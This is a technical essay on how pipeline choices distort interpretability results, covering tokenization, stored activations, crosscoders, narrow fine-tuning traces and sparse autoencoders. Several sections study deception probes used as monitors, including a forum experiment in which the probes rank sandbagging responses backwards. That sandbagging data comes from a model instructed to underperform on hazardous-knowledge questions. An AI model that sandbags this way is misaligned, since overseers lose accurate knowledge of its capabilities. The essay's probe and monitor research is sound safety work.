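A replication on GPT-2 small shows how strongly early positions can affect a fitted tool. It compared two ways of reading a next-token prediction from an intermediate activation. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the activation. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix meant to correct for what the later layers do. The matrix comes from averaging over many prompts and positions, so unusual early positions can distort it.

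The researcher measured how highly each lens ranked the full model's most likely next token, with lower numbers being better. With no positions skipped, the J-lens gave this token an average rank of 8,320 at the early layers. Skipping the first 16 positions when estimating the matrix improved the average to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. *Anthropic's J-lens*, a separate analysis, also excluded the first 16 positions for this reason.

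The logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers under every setting, ranking the correct token between 1 and 43. If it had ranked the token around 1,000, the number of skipped positions would have determined which method looked better. The replication used at most 150 text sequences to estimate the matrix, compared with about 1,000 in the original work, so it does not settle how good the J-lens is. However, it shows that the treatment of early positions can change a result by more than many reported differences.

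### Missing and doubled start tokens

Libraries differ in whether they add a start token. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models that were trained without it, such as GPT-2. If a researcher extracts one condition with TransformerLens and the other with a script that adds no start token, every text token in the first condition is one position later than in the second. In "The cat sat on the mat", position 2, counting from zero, is "cat" with a start token and "sat" without it.

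The start token can also change what the model computes. In a TransformerLens example, GPT-2 was given a sentence about Claire and Mary in which Mary gives someone a bottle of milk, so the next word should be "Claire". With a start token, the score for "Claire" was 6.75 higher than the score for "Mary", which makes "Claire" about 860 times as probable. Without one, the difference was 2.78, or about 16 times as probable. This is only one sentence, and it begins with "Claire", the position where a missing start token probably does the most damage. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that all the Gemma models it tested also predicted text less well without the start token.

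The opposite mistake is a doubled start token, which can occur when a chat template and a tokenizer each add one. Users have reported it in forum posts, including irvingjr's *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer* and *two BOS token id is right?*, which concerns Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One user in the second thread removed the extra token and noticed little change in performance. If that is typical, checking the model's answers will not reveal the duplicate.

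The duplicate can still affect activations, because it moves every later token by one position and adds another start token to an average over all tokens. Excluding only the first position may leave a second large vector in the average. In Mistral-7B, *House of Cards* found very large activations on a start token inserted later in the text, after the first full stop. A second start token with a norm near 1,000 would restore most of the length effect in the invented example. Hugging Face recommends formatting and tokenizing in a single call, or telling the tokenizer not to add special tokens when the template has already added them.

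### The same text, different tokens

The same words can be split into different tokens in two conditions. In GPT-2, "Claire" is one token after a space but two, "Cl" and "aire", at the start of a text. If one condition opens with the name and the other mentions it later, a script that reads the last token of the name compares "aire" with "Claire".

Some tokenizers silently put a space in front of every text, as *I blame the tokenizer* describes for Llama-2. The space sometimes merges with the first word and sometimes becomes a separate token, so deleting the first token does not reliably undo the change. The author had split translation prompts into a shared beginning and varying endings, and the extra space appeared in the middle of the rejoined prompts. The author fixed this by putting a globe emoji, which never merges with the space, in front of each ending and then deleting the first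 two tokens.

The way a script assembles a prompt can change its tokens. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares a training tool that tokenizes the pieces separately with a chat template that joins the text first. The opening bracket of the same marker became token 518 in one case and 29961 in the other. The two prompts look identical when printed as text, so the check has to compare token numbers. TransformerLens warns of a similar problem with Llama tokenizers, which can split a text differently depending on whether the user types the start token or the tokenizer adds it.

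Words and numbers also split into different numbers of tokens. *I blame the tokenizer* describes translating French words such as "livre" and "montagne" into German with prompts that varied in token length. Reading the last column of the padded batch would have returned padding tokens for the shorter prompts. TransformerLens shows that GPT-2 splits 2342 into "23" and "42" but keeps 2017 whole, so the same token position can hold part of a number in one sum and a complete number in another.

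Tokenizer differences are especially likely to distort comparisons between languages. Suppose a tokenizer uses 1.3 tokens per word in English and 2.6 in another language. Averaging over the last eight tokens, as Tsatsos did, would cover about six words in English but only about three in the other language. A difference between the averages might then reflect how much of each sentence they include. Using only the last token avoids this problem, but that token may be a whole word in one language and a fragment in the other.

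*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether such details can change a research result. Noël studied scores meant to show how strongly a model represents being tested. Published descriptions of the method don't specify which layers to include, whether to drop start tokens and whitespace before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, or which line endings the prompt file uses. Noël ran 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with those descriptions, on four Qwen2.5 models. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor and an order of magnitude more than the differences between the models.

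That figure combines all these choices, so it does not show how much token handling alone contributed.

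## Stored activations and comparisons between two models

Token mistakes arise before or while the model runs. Saving the activations and later comparing them with another file, or with those of a second model, can introduce more differences. An apparent difference between two models can therefore come from the models themselves, the pipeline, or the method used to analyse the activations.

### Why researchers store activations

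Storing activations saves computing time. For *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) needed about eight hours on a high-end graphics processor to collect activations from each of two small Gemma models. One layer of these models produces 2,304 numbers for each token, so activations for 100 million tokens fill about 460 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Because collection takes so long, researchers have good reason to reuse a stored file for several analyses and to compare it with activations they extract later.

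### What can differ between two files

Layer numbers are easy to confuse because the list that the model library returns starts with the first layer's input. For GPT-2, the list has 13 entries for 12 layers, as a user points out in the forum post *Last layer hidden state*. Minder and colleagues instead read the output of component 13. The software counts components from zero, so this output is entry 14 of the list.

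NVIDIA's *model output utils* warns that custom models may return only the final layer's activations where scripts expect a list covering all layers. A script that reads entry 14 would then get the final layer's activations for the fifteenth prompt in the compute batch. The result has one dimension fewer than it should, so checking its shape would catch the mistake.

The last entry can be taken before or after the final normalization, depending on the model. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that this entry may not match the output labelled as the last hidden state. The forum user asked whether GPT-2's last entry is normalized, but got no answer.

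Interpretability software can also rewrite the model's weights. TransformerLens long did this by default to make models easier to interpret. The predictions stay the same, but the activations change. In models such as GPT-2, each component first applies LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the input's coordinates and divides by their typical size. Because the average never affects any component, the library removes it from everything the components write to the residual stream (TransformerLens source comments, 2025). An activation of (3, 5, 10) becomes (−3, −1, 4), and all later components compute the same results.

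A probe can easily detect this change, because the coordinates of a centred activation add up to zero. Suppose the activations for safe prompts come from a centred file, and those for unsafe prompts come from an uncentred file in which the coordinates of every activation have a positive average. A probe that adds up the coordinates then separates the classes perfectly.

LayerNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. The library moves both into the next component, which changes any activation recorded directly after the normalization. The library also centres the model's output scores, which turns 5, 3 and 1 into 2, 0 and −2 without changing the probabilities. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. For these, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* recommends turning off the centring and the handling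 of constants when moving the normalization weights.

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loading command that keeps the original weights unless the user requests the changes. The old command still works, so two researchers with the same model, prompts and library version can get different activations if they load the model differently. The old command also runs the library's own version of each model, and Larson notes that any difference from Hugging Face's version was a possible source of hidden bugs.

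TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends rewritten weights for the logit lens and original weights for matching Hugging Face's output scores. Two files being compared should use the same setting, whichever it is.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of several sub-networks. Small numerical differences between libraries can grow in these models because they can change which sub-networks a token passes through. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the error in the output scores at half precision. The error is small on average, but this figure is of little use for judging the error on tokens whose sub-networks changed.

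The number format on disk can cause larger errors. A script that computes Gemma-3-4B's activations correctly in bf16 but saves them in fp16 would turn the largest ones into infinities.

### Comparing a base model with its chat version

Developers usually make a chat model by further training, or fine-tuning, a base model on conversations. Running both models on the same text can show what the fine-tuning changed, but no single kind of text is normal input for both.

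The chat template is the most obvious problem. If both models receive it, the base model processes markers it may have rarely seen in training. If only the chat model receives it, the two models process different tokens. Minder and colleagues used the template for both Gemma models. For Llama, where some template markers had very different embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input), they replaced those markers with line breaks and hash signs. This replacement makes the inputs more comparable, but the chat model then runs outside its usual format.

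Dropping the template can hide a real difference between the base and chat models. In one experiment, the team ran the later layers of the Gemma chat model on the base model's activations, except at template tokens, where it kept the chat model's own. Keeping only those activations recovered much of the chat model's behaviour. The template can therefore introduce a pipeline asymmetry, but the chat model also works differently at template tokens.

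For its main experiment, the team used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model, so the text was typical of that model but not of the base model. The results were similar when the team repeated the experiment on conversations with responses from other models. The choice of tokens made a larger difference. The two models' predictions differed more than three times as much over nine tokens near the start of a response as over the full response.

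Differences in activation scale can also mislead, and the Gemma chat model's activations were larger than the base model's. If fine-tuning only multiplied every activation by 1.2, subtracting the base activations would leave a fifth of each base activation. This remainder would vary with the text, so it could look like new content.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (October 2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that subtracting one model's activations from another's can reveal traces of fine-tuning. They studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. Safety researchers build such models to study unwanted behaviour under controlled conditions.

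The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, it subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. It then translated these averages into words, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as the model generated text. With the averages added, the model trained on baking began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

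To measure how informative the differences were, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the subject of the fine-tuning. With five test prompts, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent identified specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

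This is a real property of the fine-tuned models, because each pair of models processed the same unrelated text. An intervention supports this. The team replaced the fine-tuned activation h_ft with

P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

δ is the average difference, and P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ. The formula restores the original model's value along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, but made predictions on ordinary text better in the Qwen and Llama models. The team concludes that the models had overfitted to the subject shared by every training example, since always representing it improved predictions on that data. The third model, Gemma, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect, so that result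 is hard to interpret.

The trace misleads researchers who treat these models as examples of fine-tuning in general. In the same study, training on somewhat broader domains left a weaker trace, and ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. A tool that finds the hidden purpose of a narrowly tuned model may therefore fail on a commercial chat model. The narrow signal also masked the broad one. The agent identified the narrow subject about as well when the team compared fine-tuned chat models with base models, even though that difference also included all of the chat training.

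A difference in topic can also be mistaken for the behaviour under study. A model trained on bad medical advice gives bad advice, but it also leans towards medicine constantly, unlike the original model. A probe trained to tell the two models apart could rely only on that lean. A model trained on good medical advice would be a better comparison because it should lean towards medicine too.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to each model's 40,000 fine-tuning examples reduced the trace substantially. With 40,000 unrelated texts, the agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. In one small Llama model, however, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil.

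### Crosscoders and features that only seemed new

Subtraction gives one average difference. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to list the individual concepts that differ. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one set of features for both. Each feature has one strength f for a given text, shared by both models, and a separate direction in each model, d_base and d_chat. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation by multiplying each feature's direction in that model by its strength, summing the results, and adding a constant.

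If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. The usual score is

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A score near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. Researchers call a feature "chat-only" if it scores 0.9 or higher, which requires its chat direction to be at least five times as long as its base direction.

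Minder and colleagues showed that the original training objective can produce such scores for concepts that both models have. Besides the reconstruction error, the objective contains an L1 penalty, f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), meant to limit the number of active features. This penalty can produce the misleading scores in two ways.

One artifact is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept contributes a length of 1.5 to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation, which would give a score of 0.83. If the objective is the squared error plus the length of each direction, the best solution shortens each direction by 0.5, to 1.0 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The score rises to 1, and the concept looks absent from the base model.

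The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only and a base-only feature. If the concept has a strength of 2 and a direction of length 3 in each model, the penalty for one shared feature is 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. The penalty for two separate features is also 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12, so it does not favor the shared one. In Gemma, the team found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions were nearly the same.

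The team developed a test called latent scaling to find false chat-only features. For each feature, it computes the multiple of f × d_chat that best fits the base model's activations and the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on separate parts of the base activation shows why a feature falsely appeared to be chat-only. The concept is found in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct if the cause is complete shrinkage, and in the part that other features reconstructed if the cause is latent decoupling.

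The team then trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, an objective that does not penalize length. It keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token on average in Gemma, and sets the rest to zero. A weak base direction can now remain nonzero, and splitting a concept into two features takes up two of the kept places instead of one. In the table, a feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

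| Models compared | L1: features specific to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: features specific to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
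| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reasoning training | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The same team designed the test and chose the new objective, so a separate check on behaviour is valuable. The check was to add chat features to the base model's Gemma activations, run the chat model's later layers on the result, and measure how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest Δ scores closed 50% of the gap near the start of responses, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the high-scoring half did no better than the low-scoring half. The full set of features from either crosscoder closed about 78% of the gap, so the L1 crosscoder had captured the difference between the models, but its Δ scores did not identify the features that mattered most.

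BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same preference in standard crosscoders. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one, suggests that the standard objective overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ a lot. The zeros in the table therefore don't show that medical or reasoning training added nothing new.

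### Separating the model, the pipeline and the method

The two Gemma crosscoders used the same models, layer and training text and differed mainly in their objectives, so the false chat-only features are an artifact of the method. Running a second method on the same stored activations is a natural way to check for this kind of error, but it can't reveal a pipeline asymmetry because both methods would use the same distorted activations.

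Negative controls can separate artefacts of the crosscoder method from artefacts of the pipeline. If a researcher trains a crosscoder on two copies of one activation file, the copies are identical, so any feature that appears to belong to only one must come from the method. The L1 penalty could produce such features because it doesn't favour one shared feature over a separate feature for each copy. If the researcher instead extracts activations from the same model twice, once with each compared model's template and settings, any one-sided features beyond those in the first control come from the pipeline.

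## A deception probe whose result depended on which tokens were averaged

In an experiment described on an online forum in 2026, a researcher rewrote a set of answers in a fixed format and scored them with deception probes. The new format improved the ranking when the pipeline averaged every token of the answer, but worsened it when the pipeline averaged only the last four tokens.

### Deceptive answers ranked below honest ones

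The experiment developed from an earlier attempt to extend work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Apollo had trained linear probes to tell honest from deceptive responses by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. The forum author reproduced nine of the published values from Apollo's released scores, then applied a similar method to five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

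Each small model processed responses written by the large model instead of generating its own. Each probe used the small model's activations, averaged over all response tokens at a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. The training data were 84 honest and 203 deceptive role-play dialogues. On held-out role-play dialogues, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.936.

The author then tested the same probes on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* explains that the model in this dataset was instructed to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge. The AUROCs for the five models ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, well below chance. The probes usually scored deceptive answers lower than honest ones, so they were detecting a difference between the two classes, but in the opposite direction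 from the role-play data.

Reversing the sign of the scores would raise the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but someone using the probe as a monitor would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to do this. The research group EleutherAI reported in August 2026 that all five linear deception probes it tested also gave reversed scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Format was an obvious possible explanation, because the role-play responses were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses were multiple-choice answers with reasoning and tags marking their parts. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model, even the smallest, which suggests that the text contained easy clues. Probes often depend on such clues. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing the textual evidence of a behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38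 points.

### A test fixed in advance

To examine format, the author made two new versions of each sandbagging response. One removed the tags. The other replaced the whole response with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the original answer. Both versions kept the original label.

In exploratory runs, removing the tags made little difference. The fixed sentence raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B, and on the Llama model its effect changed direction depending on which tokens the author averaged. The author used these runs to choose the last four tokens as the alternative to the full response, then settled the procedure before analysing Llama-3.2-3B. This matters because a researcher who tries several token windows on the final data can pick the one with the most striking result.

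The author trained a separate probe for each pooling rule on 287 role-play examples, and applied it to 912 sandbagging responses in both formats.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 before rounding. Resampling the 912 responses 10,000 times gave a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Each resample used the same responses in all four conditions, so a different mix of questions between conditions cannot explain the gap.

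The template changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 on average across the two pooling rules, because the gain under one rule almost cancelled the loss under the other. Reporting only this average would suggest that format hardly matters. The effect would look large in a study that used only one pooling rule, but its direction would depend on the rule.

Neither rule produced a useful detector. The best of the four values, 0.577, is only a little better than chance, and with the template both probes still tended to rank honest answers above deceptive ones.

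### How pooling decides what reaches the probe

A response can be divided into parts, such as tags, reasoning and the final answer. If part k has n_k of the response's L tokens and an average activation m_k, the pooled activation is

Σ (n_k / L) m_k

and a linear probe's score is

Σ (n_k / L) (w·m_k) + b

Each part's influence on the score therefore depends on its share of the averaged tokens and on how strongly its activations point along the probe's weights w. The forum author also centred each pooled vector and rescaled it to length 1, which changes the size of the score but not the relative shares of the parts.

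In an invented example, a sandbagging response has 200 tokens: 170 of reasoning, 10 of answer and 20 of tags, including a closing tag in the last four. The template sentence has 10 tokens if the answer is a single letter.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85% reasoning, 10% tags, 5% answer | 80% fixed wording, 10% answer letter, 10% full stop |
| Last four | 100% closing tag | 50% fixed wording, 25% answer letter, 25% full stop |

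When activations are averaged over the full response, the template removes the reasoning, which contributed most of the pooled vector. Averaging only the last four tokens already excludes the reasoning from direct contribution, so the template's direct effect is to replace a closing tag with the end of a sentence. Because the same edit changes the two averages differently, it could move the score in different directions.

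Removing only the tags did little under full-response averaging, probably because they made up a small share of the tokens. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found a similar pattern with typing errors, which shift activations strongly at the misspelt token and much less at later ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a set of common typing errors lowered the true-positive rate of single-position probes by 12 percentage points. Probes that combined several positions lost at most 0.5 points when the disturbance was local, but about 3.8 points when it was spread through the text. Differences in writing style or reasoning are also spread through the text, so averaging will not remove them.

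Attention also carries information from the question, the instructions and any earlier reasoning into the last four tokens. This is how the probes could still separate the labels slightly when every response used the same sentence.

Pooling also affects what the probe learns. A probe trained on full role-play responses can use the style of the whole dialogue, while one trained on the last four tokens can use only what the activations at the end contain. The forum experiment changed training and test pooling together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Applying each probe to activations pooled by the other rule would help separate their effects.

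### When averaging only divides by length

In one common design, the effect of averaging has an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, took a claim, added "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and trained probes on the difference between their activations. Because tokens cannot access later ones, the two copies have identical activations until the last token. Averaging each copy over its L tokens and subtracting therefore gives

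(h_Yes − h_No) / L

where h is the activation at the last token. The average contains no information that the last token lacks, but it adds the length of the text. On 5,030 short factual claims, the measured ratio between the two differences matched the number of tokens with an average error of 0.002.

The median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens for these claims and about 195 for film reviews, so averaging shrinks the last-token difference between "Yes" and "No" about ten times as much for a review. Suppose this difference contributes 3.6 to a probe's score before averaging, and the probe has an offset of −0.1. An 18-token claim then scores 3.6/18 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the probe accepts it. A 195-token review scores 3.6/195 − 0.1, or about −0.08, and the probe rejects it, even though the model's last-token difference is the same in both cases.

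Gorbett and colleagues measured how often probes on two different models both accepted the same false claim. Using the last token instead of the average reduced this rate from 11.0% to 9.1% for difference-of-means probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% for logistic probes. For difference-of-means probes, the rate fell by nine percentage points on a dataset with longer claims and by less than one on the short factual claims, as the formula predicts. Their main conclusions held with either method. The formula does not explain the forum experiment's result, because that experiment did not use pairs of this kind. But the formula does show that averaging can make results depend on text length even when padding and start tokens are not the cause.

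### An error in the training replies

After the main analysis, the forum author found a mistake in the code. Some role-play examples included the beginning of the assistant's reply, which the response was supposed to continue. The code instead opened a new assistant message, so the model processed extra formatting tokens in the middle of what should have been one reply. This pipeline asymmetry between the training and test data could have affected both probes.

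The author first confirmed that the old code still reproduced the saved activations, then corrected the error and repeated the analysis with the same training and test examples. Checking the old code first made it possible to attribute any change in the results to the correction.

| Tokens averaged | Change in AUROC with the error | Change in AUROC after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Full response | +0.207 | +0.201 |
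| Last four tokens | −0.192 | −0.194 |
| Difference between the changes | 0.400 | 0.395 |

The mistake therefore had little to do with the main result. Some records of the original run were missing, so the author could not verify every detail.

### Labels that followed the question source

The sandbagging data had a larger problem. The questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry. Because the model had instructions to underperform on dangerous topics, nearly all the deceptive answers were to WMDP questions and nearly all the honest ones to MMLU questions. Only 21 deceptive answers came from MMLU, and only 29 honest ones from WMDP. A score based only on each question's source predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946.

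The design is almost completely confounded. The formula of Nygaard and colleagues gives an effective sample size of about 47 for comparing honest and deceptive answers within each source, compared with a nominal size of about 225. The 912 responses estimate a difference in means about as precisely as 190 responses would in a balanced design.

The AUROCs may therefore mostly reflect how the probes rank dangerous questions against general ones, rather than deception. The author does not know whether the probes used this clue. The opposite changes under the two pooling rules also appeared within each source, before and after the code correction, so the source alone is less likely to have caused them. But each of these checks relies on a group of only 21 or 29 answers.

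### How much the pooling result supports

The experiment gives good evidence that pooling mattered in this setup. The gap is large, the author fixed the test in advance, and the pattern remained after the correction. The experiment is much weaker evidence about deception probes in general, because it is one forum study and its confirmation used one model from the same family as the exploratory Llama model. The confirmation model was also one of the five in the original study, so it was new only to the follow-up. The interval leaves out the variation that retraining the probes on other dialogues would add, which could be considerable with only 84 honest role-play dialogues available.

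The template is also a crude test of format. It removed the reasoning along with the layout, shortened the response and always put the answer near the end. Any of these could have changed the scores, so the author does not claim that format caused the original reversal.

Larger studies disagree about how much pooling matters. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was reliable, and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On data like the training data, averaging all response tokens scored 0.58 and using only the last response token scored 0.57. When the probes had been trained on a different task, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09. Comparing the two methods only on data like the training data would have missed this larger gap.

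Full averaging did better in that study, whereas the last four tokens did better on the original responses in the forum experiment. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* also found full averaging among the strongest methods across its datasets, and single-token methods did worse. Which rule works better probably depends on where the relevant information lies in the training and test responses.

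Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, provide the strongest evidence that pooling often matters little. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompt, training facts, layer and choice of tokens. The choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in performance, while the system prompt explained 70.6%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the shares were 0.3% and 71.0%.

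Despite these figures, token selection could still have a large effect in a particular case. The training responses were short statements of fact, so the selections had less varied text to choose from. The 0.6% is also an average effect across all the other settings. If a selection helped with one prompt and hurt with another, the effects would cancel in that average and count towards the 23.6% of variance the analysis left unexplained. The forum result is of this kind, since the template's effect reversed when the pooling rule changed.

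Natarajan and colleagues also chose their tokens to keep the probe from using the truth of the statement. They usually left out the last five, so that a response about the blue whale stopped before the word that made it true or false. The probe then had to rely on the effect of the honest or deceptive instructions. Averaging only the last four tokens would have kept the part they wanted to exclude.

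### Choosing where to measure a sparse autoencoder's features

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) showed that the choice of token can also distort comparisons between sparse autoencoders. Researchers often test whether an autoencoder's feature matters by switching it off and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. To switch off a feature with direction d and strength a at some token, they replace the activation h with h − a·d.

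A feature can be active at dozens or hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually test the effect of switching it off at the token where it is strongest. That token can differ between autoencoders. Suppose that in each of two autoencoders, switching off a feature has an effect of 0.8 at one token and 0.2 at another. If the feature is strongest at the first token in one autoencoder and at the second token in the other, the usual test gives 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, and the autoencoders appear to differ.

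To measure this effect, Noël trained six autoencoders on each of two small Gemma models. The six for each model started from the same random values, so feature 50, for example, began as the same direction in each. They differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate, the number of active features or the order of the texts. On an evaluation set of 384 text sequences, two autoencoders had the same strongest token for only 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. Random choice among the tokens where each feature was active would have given 3.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

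Noël then tested the same features at tokens where all six autoencoders activated them. The table shows the share of variance that looked like differences between autoencoders on individual features.

| Model | Each autoencoder's own strongest tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means the method could not distinguish the disagreement from zero. A second rule for choosing shared tokens gave 0.0% and 6.3%, so part of the improvement on the smaller model came from the first rule. In an earlier version of the paper, Noël used each autoencoder's own tokens and concluded that causal importance was not a property of the feature, but withdrew that conclusion after controlling the position.

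Agreement on the strongest token in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the evaluation set grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, because each feature had more places where it could be strongest. The disagreement also appears among six autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection, which Noël did not train. Pairs of these had the same strongest token for 30% to 48% of their matched features.

The variance results cover only two models from one family. They also exclude features without enough shared tokens, leaving 55% of the tested features in one model and 35% in the other. The excluded features tended to have less consistent positions, so the effect may be larger in practice. Noël examined five published papers that used this kind of test, and only one stated which token it had used.

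## Reasoning types that could not be separated from their source datasets

In the sandbagging data, the source of each question almost determined its label. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which source and label coincided completely. A probe distinguished three types of reasoning perfectly, but it did no better than chance after the team removed the differences between the source datasets. The team concluded that the separation came entirely from the format of the tasks. But the correction would have given the same result even if the model did represent types of reasoning, so these data can't show whether it does.

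### A perfect probe and its correction

Deduction applies rules to reach a conclusion that must follow, induction generalizes from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of an observation. The team took 250 questions for each type from a different benchmark and labeled them by benchmark alone: for deduction, logic problems from LogiQA 2.0; for induction, science questions from ARC-Challenge; and for abduction, αNLI questions about which of two hypotheses better explains two observations.

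The team ran all 750 questions through Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, and recorded the activation at the last prompt token. At layer 32, a linear probe predicted the reasoning type of held-out questions with 100% accuracy. A second probe predicted the source benchmark equally well, but this adds no information because the two sets of labels divide the questions identically. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the team used only the two benchmarks with four answer options, so the number of options was not the only difference between the benchmarks.

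The team then regressed each activation on the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, and kept only the residuals. New probes trained on these residuals reached about 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

### Why the corrected accuracy had to be near chance

A regression that includes the source benchmark as a predictor accounts for at least the average activation of each benchmark, so subtracting its predictions leaves every benchmark with an average of zero. Because each benchmark supplied exactly one reasoning type, every reasoning type also has an average of zero after the subtraction.

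*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear probe cannot beat a constant answer when all classes have the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation. Under any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, replacing every score in a class with the class's average score cannot increase the overall loss. If all classes have the same average activation, these average scores are identical, so a probe that ignores its input does at least as well as any other. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat a constant answer, the class averages must be equal.

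In an invented example, each activation is a single number and each benchmark supplies two questions.

| Benchmark and type | Activations | Average | After residualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA, deductive | 3 and 5 | 4 | −1 and 1 |
| ARC, inductive | −1 and 1 | 0 | −1 and 1 |
| αNLI, abductive | −5 and −3 | −4 | −1 and 1 |

Before the correction, a probe can separate the three types perfectly. Afterwards, the types have identical activations, and no probe can be right more than a third of the time. This is true whether the averages of 4, 0 and −4 come from the type of reasoning, the format, or a mixture of the two.

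Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions slightly and so doesn't fully remove each average. With a penalty of 1, a common default, and 250 questions per benchmark, about 1/251 of the original offset, or 0.4%, would remain. Testing on held-out questions doesn't help either. If the correction uses all the questions, a type whose training questions average slightly above zero must have held-out questions that average slightly below it, so the probe learns a difference that is reversed in the held-out questions.

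The team acknowledges that removing the source may also remove genuine signal, and suggests removing only option count and response length in future work. That would not settle the question. If accuracy stayed high, the probe could still be using vocabulary or subject matter. If accuracy fell, the correction might have removed reasoning along with format. The abductive questions are exactly those with two answer options, and response length may depend on how the model reasons.

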